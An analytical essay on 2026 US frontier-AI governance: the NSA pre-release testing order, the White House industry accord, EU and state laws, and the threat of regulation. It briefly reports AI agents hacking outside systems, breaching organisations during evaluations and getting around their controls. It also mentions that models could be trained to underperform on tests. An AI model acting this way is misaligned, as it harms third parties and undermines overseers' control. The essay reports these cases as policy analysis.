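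The most important change was to how long the government could have a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days. The signed order reduced this to 30, although some industry officials had pushed for 14. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes both changes.

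The companies evidently got some but not all of what they wanted. The period fell from 90 days to 30 rather than to 14, which is 79% of the reduction they sought. Nobody has published a record of the negotiations, so internal disagreements could also have produced the cut. Dropping the mandatory review was a larger concession, and it is even less clear who obtained it.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

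The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the partners that will get early access.

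The 30-day maximum applies to the government's head start over other trusted partners, so a model's public release may come later. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer the NSA five days and still comply.

The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. If NSA testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, the order gives them no power to stop its release.

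### What the classified threshold changes

Under the Seoul commitments, companies chose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Here an intelligence agency with its own cyber expertise chooses the threshold, which gives the government more say over one part of the process. This also reverses the usual imbalance of information. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public won't get to comment, as it normally can on federal standards.

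If the tests weren't secret, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is too high or too low. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

The third part of the framework offers companies something in return. A hospital or bank with early access to a powerful model could find flaws in its systems before criminals do, and the developer would gain a customer. This is close to orchestration in the strict sense, because the government enlists the developer to help operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies have much less reason to resist this work than to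 resist a request to delay a model.

Early access could also become a means of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government might use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department makes this concern more credible. Companies that come to expect such treatment will have less reason to tell officials about problems voluntarily.

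### The framework nobody published

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been finished on time but didn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. The order had classified the tests but not the framework, so many observers had expected to see it.

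On 4 August officials reviewed it with companies. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with several smaller companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists Google.

Companies that attended the meeting may not have joined the framework. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, and CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported that it hadn't confirmed which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public had no list of participants to check promises against. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected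 to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Some of the contents did reach the press. People familiar with the meetings described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open models | Excluded, with an explicit statement that the framework doesn't restrict them once released |
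| Security during the review | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration rather than one office |
| Less advanced companies | Many likely to be left out |

Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. But the exclusion fits the administration's wish to avoid burdening the industry, and officials may have judged that the most capable models would be closed anyway.

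The limits on employees' access may matter to companies as much as the 30 days. If they apply to a developer's own staff, the company can't freely use its best model for research while officials test it. That would burden the company even if the review didn't delay the release.

The framework may have changed little for companies already working with the government, which were giving it some access to models before deployment. OpenAI had supplied GPT-5.5 before the order existed, and it worked closely with the government before introducing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said later that month that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini suggests that the August talks probably aimed to formalise such arrangements. The NSA's threshold and the joint choice of partners are the clearest additions under the first test of additionality, which is whether a text goes beyond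 earlier practice.

### Access backed by export controls

The government also had coercive tools. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again. All this happened in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models under one of its sections. That disclaimer leaves powers under other laws intact.

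Export controls are a form of hierarchy, since the company has to obey them. The work that followed looks more like co-optation, because the government relied on expertise that Anthropic already had while holding a power over the company that an orchestrator wouldn't have. To decide that the models shouldn't be on sale yet, the government didn't need to know as much about them as Anthropic did.

This is stronger evidence of steering than a signature on a voluntary code, because withdrawing two new models was costly. But outsiders don't know what security changes Anthropic made or which of them it had already planned. A government with limited expertise can also block the wrong model or demand changes that do little for safety. State testers would be most useful here, since they could help officials avoid these mistakes.

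### When governments learned about incidents

Testing shortly before release can't reveal everything that happens during development. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. But several of the year's incidents happened before that stage, while companies were still evaluating their AI agents.

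OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A duty to inform the government would have made little difference that week, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

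Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the breaches more than two months after some of the tests. Anthropic may have needed part of that time to discover the breaches.

A different kind of delay occurred in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. The company may have been checking what had happened, and a hasty report could have been wrong. But officials can't help contain an incident or warn others about it until they know it has occurred.

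In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices cover agents that act without instruction and get around their controls. Under them, companies should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. ExecutiveGov describes all ten as voluntary.

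The White House accord of September 2026 may add another source of information. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor with access to a company's records could notice an incident that the company had missed or been slow to report, though whether the government would hear about it depends on whom the auditor has to tell.

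## When do companies enlist governments to endorse their own rules?

The White House accord, which promises external auditors, reportedly began as a draft by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. His company brought the draft to the president, whereas governments had approached companies about the earlier codes, even when the companies had already worked out much of the content.

In reverse orchestration, companies write a voluntary code and enlist a government to endorse it. The term doesn't appear to be established in published research, so it is best understood as an extension of orchestration theory. Abbott and colleagues use a definition of orchestration that allows for orchestrators outside government, and other researchers have already given companies that role. A table in *Understanding how city networks are leveraging climate action* lists the engineering company Siemens,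 alongside the World Bank, as an orchestrator that works through standards bodies, partly to improve the return on investments. Reverse orchestration is unusual in that the intermediary is a government.

A company that wants officials to endorse its code has to find some who already want something similar, then make endorsement easy for them. A finished draft saves them work they may lack the expertise to do, and a list of willing signatories saves them months of persuasion. In return, the officials lend the code their authority, which the company may hope will influence customers, competitors or members of Congress.

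To identify reverse orchestration, an outsider needs to know who wrote the text and who approached the other side first. The Seoul commitments borrowed from frameworks that three companies had already published, but British and South Korean officials issued the invitations, so the commitments fit only half of the definition.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

In ordinary lobbying, a company tries to change what the government does, such as which laws it passes or which officials it appoints. For example, industry officials pushed to cut the government's early access to new models to 14 days in the June 2026 order. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that Dina Powell McCormick has spent the past year pressing Meta's interests with officials across Washington. In reverse orchestration, a company proposes rules for itself and asks the government to approve them.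 The company can still be trying to change what the government does, since an approved code may persuade officials to drop a stricter plan.

Whether reverse orchestration counts as regulatory capture depends on the definition. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a common one, under which a regulator is captured when it advances the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's much broader definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Reverse orchestration always counts as capture under the broad definition, but so does most successful lobbying. It counts under the narrower one only if the endorsed code serves companies at the public's expense. A company might instead write a strict code and seek official backing because it wants its competitors to meet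 the same standard.

Regulatory capture is still a serious concern in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that favour it: rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know more than their regulators. Under these conditions, government officials may accept a company's draft because they can't tell what is missing.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider. The interviews record what experts believed two years before the accord and can't show how often companies succeeded. But circulating the first draft fits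 the description of agenda-setting, since other people then argue about that draft instead of writing their own.

Later research examines particular channels of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for industry's ideas of the public interest in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. Companies can also influence the research that officials read. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the proposal didn't disclose, and one of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, come closest to describing reverse orchestration. They argue that companies can use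 safety practices to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

### What companies gain from an endorsement

Vogel (2007) observed in *Private Global Business Regulation* that many global companies adopted voluntary standards in response to activists, partly to avoid further regulation. Government endorsement can make such standards more useful to the companies.

One benefit of government endorsement is public trust, which AI companies needed by September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. After the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology (quoted in *White House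 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). A president's signature attracts attention that a company's own announcement wouldn't, although it doesn't show whether a model is safe.

An endorsement can also lose its value if the government that gave it becomes unpopular. Days after Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, reported that the administration had called off the event. Some people in the industry, including at Meta, had begun to ask whether their outreach to Trump's Washington had done them more harm than good. Companies may find it harder to win one party's support for a code that the other has endorsed.

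An endorsed code also gives companies an argument against stricter law, because they can tell legislators that a remedy is already in place and ask them to wait for results. But the accord calls its controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and says it may make sense to put them into law over time, so a signatory that later opposed such a law would have to explain why a critical measure should stay optional. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

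The third benefit is a common rule for competitors. Suppose an outside audit delays a new model by two weeks. The company loses $20 million in sales during the delay and another $100 million from customers who switch to a rival. It values the extra trust and the lower risk of accidents at $50 million, so it would refuse to be audited alone. If its rivals accept the same audit and nobody switches, the cost falls to $20 million and the audit becomes worthwhile. This works only if the rivals keep their word. A government endorsement makes breaking it more embarrassing, but doesn't stop a company from skipping the audit to win customers.

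Common rules can also protect large companies from smaller ones. According to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, Vice President JD Vance warned that proposals for tougher AI regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that stood to benefit from new rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI developers were already unhappy in August about the unpublished testing framework that the White House had discussed with the industry's major players. The accord is too vague to keep anyone out of the market, but a detailed audit standard written by the six signatories could, because an audit takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

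Companies therefore have most reason to seek an endorsement when accidents have damaged trust and officials are seriously considering a stricter rule. They are most likely to get it when officials care more about reaching an agreement quickly than about writing it themselves. All these conditions were present in Washington in September 2026, but a single case can't show how general the pattern is.

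### Who wrote the accord

Over the summer, the Trump administration was considering a new body to test advanced AI models for security risks before release. It would have resembled the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that oversees American securities firms. Senior officials and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg opposed it in a call with Trump in mid-August, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a Politico report. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had suggested a looser, voluntary arrangement modelled on the film industry's trade association. Elon Musk supported Sacks's proposal.

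On 24 September Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. They discussed their concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles the companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over. Five days after the dinner, Zuckerberg presented the text at a White House lunch.

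Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the story, citing one person familiar with the matter and two who confirmed the account. Politico then cited five people who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). This is good evidence by the standards of anonymous sourcing, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

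Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Officials may have changed a few words or added a layer of control, and outsiders would need the successive drafts to know which. So the accord fits reverse orchestration well, but it may not be a pure case.

The signed page does not show this history. On the morning of 30 September, hours before Gold's story appeared, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump had "extracted" the agreement. Mascellino wrote that the White House had "secured" it, the word the Biden White House also used about its own commitments in 2023. Reporters who had only the ceremony to go on could reasonably describe the accord this way. If a similar draft preceded any of the earlier codes, the announcements wouldn't have revealed it either.

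### The four layers and earlier promises

The accord is about 300 words long. Six executives signed it alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. It sets no penalties and originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

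All six companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments and published some kind of safety framework. All except xAI had also accepted the 2023 White House commitments.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Closest earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks (2023); safety frameworks (Seoul) |
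| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | A general promise to empower trust and safety teams (2023) |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside testing for major releases (2023); embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September 2026) |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | None in the earlier codes |

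The first layer mostly repeats existing promises. Its newest part is the clause on hacking and unintended access, which responds to incidents in the previous months. Companies that had just disclosed such incidents already had strong reasons to prevent more, including the risk of lawsuits. The clause may still help at a company that has had no incident and hasn't looked for one.

Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the second layer is new only if it gives those teams more power. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had staff who saw the problem but couldn't make executives act on it. The accord says that companies will "empower" a team, but doesn't specify whether the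 team can halt training or delay a release.

Outside evaluation had become a prominent issue that month. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Musk posted that "Dario is right", which was not a pledge. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal law also included third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

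For Anthropic and OpenAI, the third layer added little and may have required less than they had promised 17 days earlier. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a model develop, but an auditor who visits once a year would also satisfy the accord. The layer could mean more for the other four signatories, especially xAI, which in 2025 weakened its promise of expert testing.

The accord also leaves out Amodei's second step, coordination on pace. Zuckerberg thinks each developer should set its own pace, and Huang has rejected calls for a pause. Amodei and Altman had promised more individually but signed a text that all six companies could accept. Whoever wrote the first draft had an advantage, because the others had less than five days to respond before a presidential lunch. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting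 responsibility" for safety, as if little remained to be done.

The board committee is the clearest addition. OpenAI already had something similar, as it announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight body, but no earlier code required the other companies to have one. How much such a committee can do depends on whether its members can oppose management. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who would judge his safety controls owe their seats largely to him.

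### The companies that didn't sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign. Neither did Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD or the two executives from Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Huang had sought Nadella's support beforehand, so Microsoft probably chose not to sign. The reason is harder to guess. Microsoft and Amazon had both accepted the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they had no general objection to voluntary codes.

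Their absence weakens the accord as a common rule. Both companies develop advanced models, and a signatory that delays a release to satisfy its auditor could lose customers to either of them. When it was signed, the accord didn't even cover all the American companies in the room, though Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which exposes them to legal risk. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise similar concerns. The president's endorsement doesn't exempt the companies from competition law. The antitrust risk gives them a reason to want officials present when they make agreements, and to avoid agreements that would delay products.

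### The task force and its deadlines

At first the administration had no settled plan for following up. Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but named no members. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

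Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them. Counting from the charter, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

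Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA reported that the White House announced a set of dates afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Who qualifies as an auditor, and what the auditor may see |
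| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas | How detailed the announcement has to be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company sees the review |

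The wording is firmer for some steps than for others. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards, but each "will aim" to have its board committee meet. They had only four weeks to hire an auditor. A company starting from scratch could hardly choose a capable firm, negotiate access to its most sensitive systems and sign a contract in that time, so the signatories had either begun well before December or expected the first contracts to be modest.

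The order of the steps is awkward too. Auditors are to start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. The board committees are to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when an auditor hired at the end of December would have had a month to work. The Institute for Security and Technology paper criticises OpenAI's blueprint on similar grounds, arguing that the blueprint's audits and other important requirements depend on unstated prerequisites. The first board reviews will probably check that each company has a team, an auditor and a written standard, but finding out whether the controls work would take longer.

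### Did the companies' text become a means of steering?

The dates are the best evidence that officials gained some influence. Under the September text, a company could postpone its audit indefinitely without breaking its commitment. From January 2027, anyone can ask each signatory to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have missed a deadline the White House announced. The Seoul commitments suggest that deadlines can affect what companies do, because several companies published a safety framework only when the deadline arrived.

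Companies may also find it hard to refuse requests that follow from their own text. Zuckerberg had opposed the FINRA-style body, and he could have opposed a government demand for auditors as heavy-handed. But because he had proposed an auditor himself, he couldn't easily object when officials asked when Meta would hire one. A government that lacks the expertise to write a good code might therefore do better to accept the companies' draft and then press for dates and details.

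But nobody outside the meeting knows who proposed the dates. The companies may have offered them because they suited plans already under way, in which case the task force merely announced a timetable. All the December steps also build on promises the companies made in September. Steering would be clearer if officials had obtained something the companies resisted, such as an auditor chosen by the government or the publication of audit results, but there is no sign of this so far.

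The White House also weakened its position by endorsing the accord before setting any conditions. By December Trump had signed the text and praised the companies for policing themselves, so officials could no longer threaten to withhold that support. They could still criticise a company in public, leave it out of later meetings or use their powers under other laws.

Relationships that start as voluntary can become coercive over time. Abbott and colleagues give the example of British indirect rule in Sierra Leone, where officials began by enlisting and supporting traditional local leaders and ended by suppressing those who refused to serve British purposes. The case is far from AI policy, but the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court. If a signatory publicly claims to follow the accord but doesn't,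 the commission could have grounds to accuse it of misleading customers.

The accord leaves important terms undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can apparently choose and pay its own auditor, so it may prefer a lenient one. The accord doesn't specify whether the auditor must report a serious problem to the government, or whether a company must stop using a model while it fixes one. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it doesn't define "frontier". The only body it assigns to review compliance is a committee of the company's own board.

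As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed. The task force's 120 days end about two weeks after the last deadline, so its members will be able to report which companies hired an auditor. If they also publish what the auditors found, the public will get information that the companies didn't promise to disclose in the accord they wrote.

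## How much does the threat of law matter?

By the time Mark Zuckerberg presented his draft accord, the White House had spent the summer of 2026 considering a body that would test AI models before release. A voluntary text was more attractive to the companies than such a body. Political scientists call this kind of pressure the shadow of hierarchy. Companies accept voluntary rules when binding ones are the likely alternative, so a government can influence them with the threat of a law, even if it never passes one.

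*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) introduces a set of European case studies on whether rules made outside the legislature work without the threat of law. "Hierarchy" here means decisions by legislators and executives, and its "shadow" can involve inducements as well as threats. How companies respond to a threat depends on what legislators would do and how likely they are to do it.

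*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found that the threat of legislation prompted European companies to regulate themselves in two cases concerning recycling. Makers of PVC, a plastic, feared a new law, while the paper industry feared a stricter version of an existing one. The European Commission's environment department wanted legislation but its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, and this disagreement made the threat less credible.

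After the industries made their promises, the Commission did not strictly monitor compliance or punish failures. The plastics scheme worked poorly, while the paper scheme did better because companies had strong market incentives to recycle. The threat of law was enough to obtain promises in both industries, but companies needed another reason to keep them. An AI company similarly has commercial reasons to test a model for flaws that would annoy customers, but few to hold back a model that customers want.

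The Commission maintained its threat of legislation for longer in energy policy, using it to end deadlocks in a forum of regulators and companies. The forum produced workable guidelines but had more trouble with disputes over who would gain or lose money. Competition policy was an exception, Héritier and Lehmkuhl report, because the Commission's efforts to escape control by member states explained its success better than any threat did. The studies measured decisions and first steps rather than long-term changes in behaviour, so they can't show how long the effect of a threat lasts.

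### When is a promise worth keeping?

A simple condition shows how the threat works. A company keeps a promise when:

**cost of the promise < probability of the law × extra cost of the law + loss of reputation**

Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $40 million, while breaking it would do $10 million of damage to the company's reputation and create a 30% chance of a law that would cost it an extra $200 million. The expected cost of breaking the promise is then 0.3 × 200 + 10 = $70 million, so the company keeps it. If the chance of the law is only 10%, the expected cost falls to $30 million, and the company breaks the promise. The break-even probability is 15%.

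This calculation assumes that keeping the promise prevents the law. If legislators might pass it anyway, the calculation depends on how much the company's conduct changes the probability that they will.

| Invented figures | Added risk of law from breaking the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | Does the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law is likely, and keeping the promise averts it | 30 points | $70 million | Yes |
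| Law is unlikely, and keeping the promise averts it | 10 points | $30 million | No |
| Keeping the promise only lowers the risk from 30% to 20% | 10 points | $30 million | No |
| The law depends mostly on what competitors do | 5 points | $20 million | No |

The last row shows a problem for any code with several signatories. If six companies each add five points to the risk by breaking the promise, the total reaches 30%, and each company faces an expected cost of $70 million. All six would be better off if each spent $40 million to keep its promise, but none has enough reason to do so alone. A government could reduce this problem by threatening to regulate only companies that break their promise, instead of the whole industry.

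A law can also save a company money, in which case threatening to pass it achieves nothing. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow. A company with that view might welcome a moderate federal law, especially one that replaced stricter state laws.

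A company cannot avert a law that a legislature has already passed, but it may still adopt the required practices early because it will have to pay for them anyway.

### The European code of practice

The European Union passed the AI Act first and then offered companies a voluntary way to comply with it. On 10 July 2025, the EU published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

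Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that observers also expected regulators to scrutinise and fine signatories less. The White House and Seoul texts offered no comparable advantage because there was no law for companies to comply with.

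By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of its reach.

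Mistral signed the European code even though it had missed the deadline for a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, while Meta, which had published a framework, refused to sign. Meta may have been willing to write its own rules but not to let a regulator judge it by someone else's. The AI Act still applies to Meta, and Mistral's signature doesn't show that it complies with the Act.

The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that the companies had a choice, though the law made signing more convenient than refusing.

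The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The British and American testing institutes depend on companies to give them access. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to sign a year before the Commission's powers began, so the prospect of enforcement was enough to get them to sign.

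The powers matter more for whether companies keep their commitments. In the plastics case, nothing happened to companies that broke theirs, whereas a developer that neglects its duties under the AI Act now risks losing access to the European market. If a company gave the Commission something it had previously refused, that would be clear evidence that the powers have an effect.

### Promises that became state law

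In the United States, several states have made voluntary promises legally binding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish a framework | Companies that signed | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
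| Which risks it covers | Severe risks, which the company defines | Catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The company | The company |
| How the company can change it | By publishing its reasons | By publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Penalty for not following it | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 applies even to companies that never signed a voluntary code, and it requires them to follow their own written policies. But it leaves the most important decisions to them. A company can set a high threshold, and the law doesn't require it to pause when a model reaches it. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allows such a change if the developer explains it publicly.

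The maximum fine of one million dollars is also small for these companies. It is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. A court case might damage a company's reputation more than the fine would hurt its budget.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits. The White House accord also promises an external auditor but sets no schedule for audits.

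Most bills are a much weaker threat. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count covers every kind of AI bill, so it is only a rough guide to the chances of a law on frontier models. Even so, if a company gave in to every bill, most of its concessions would be to bills that would not have passed anyway.

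Companies can also try to stop the law itself. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

### When a government disowns the threat

A government can weaken the threat by opposing new rules, even ones close to what companies have already promised. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, plans to bring it back.

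The Trump administration has also tried to override laws that states have already passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three main steps:

- In December 2025, an executive order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
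- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that some state laws, such as Colorado's, are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

None of the three is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. Congress had declined to do so in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

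Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The state may have had other reasons, but a company watching the case could conclude that a state law may not last.

The European case studies suggest that divided governments make weaker threats. That was true inside the European Commission, where two departments had to agree on a single proposal. But American states can pass laws without the agreement of Washington or one another. California can pass a law that the president dislikes, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has to worry about every large state. Only a federal law that reliably overrides state laws would remove that worry.

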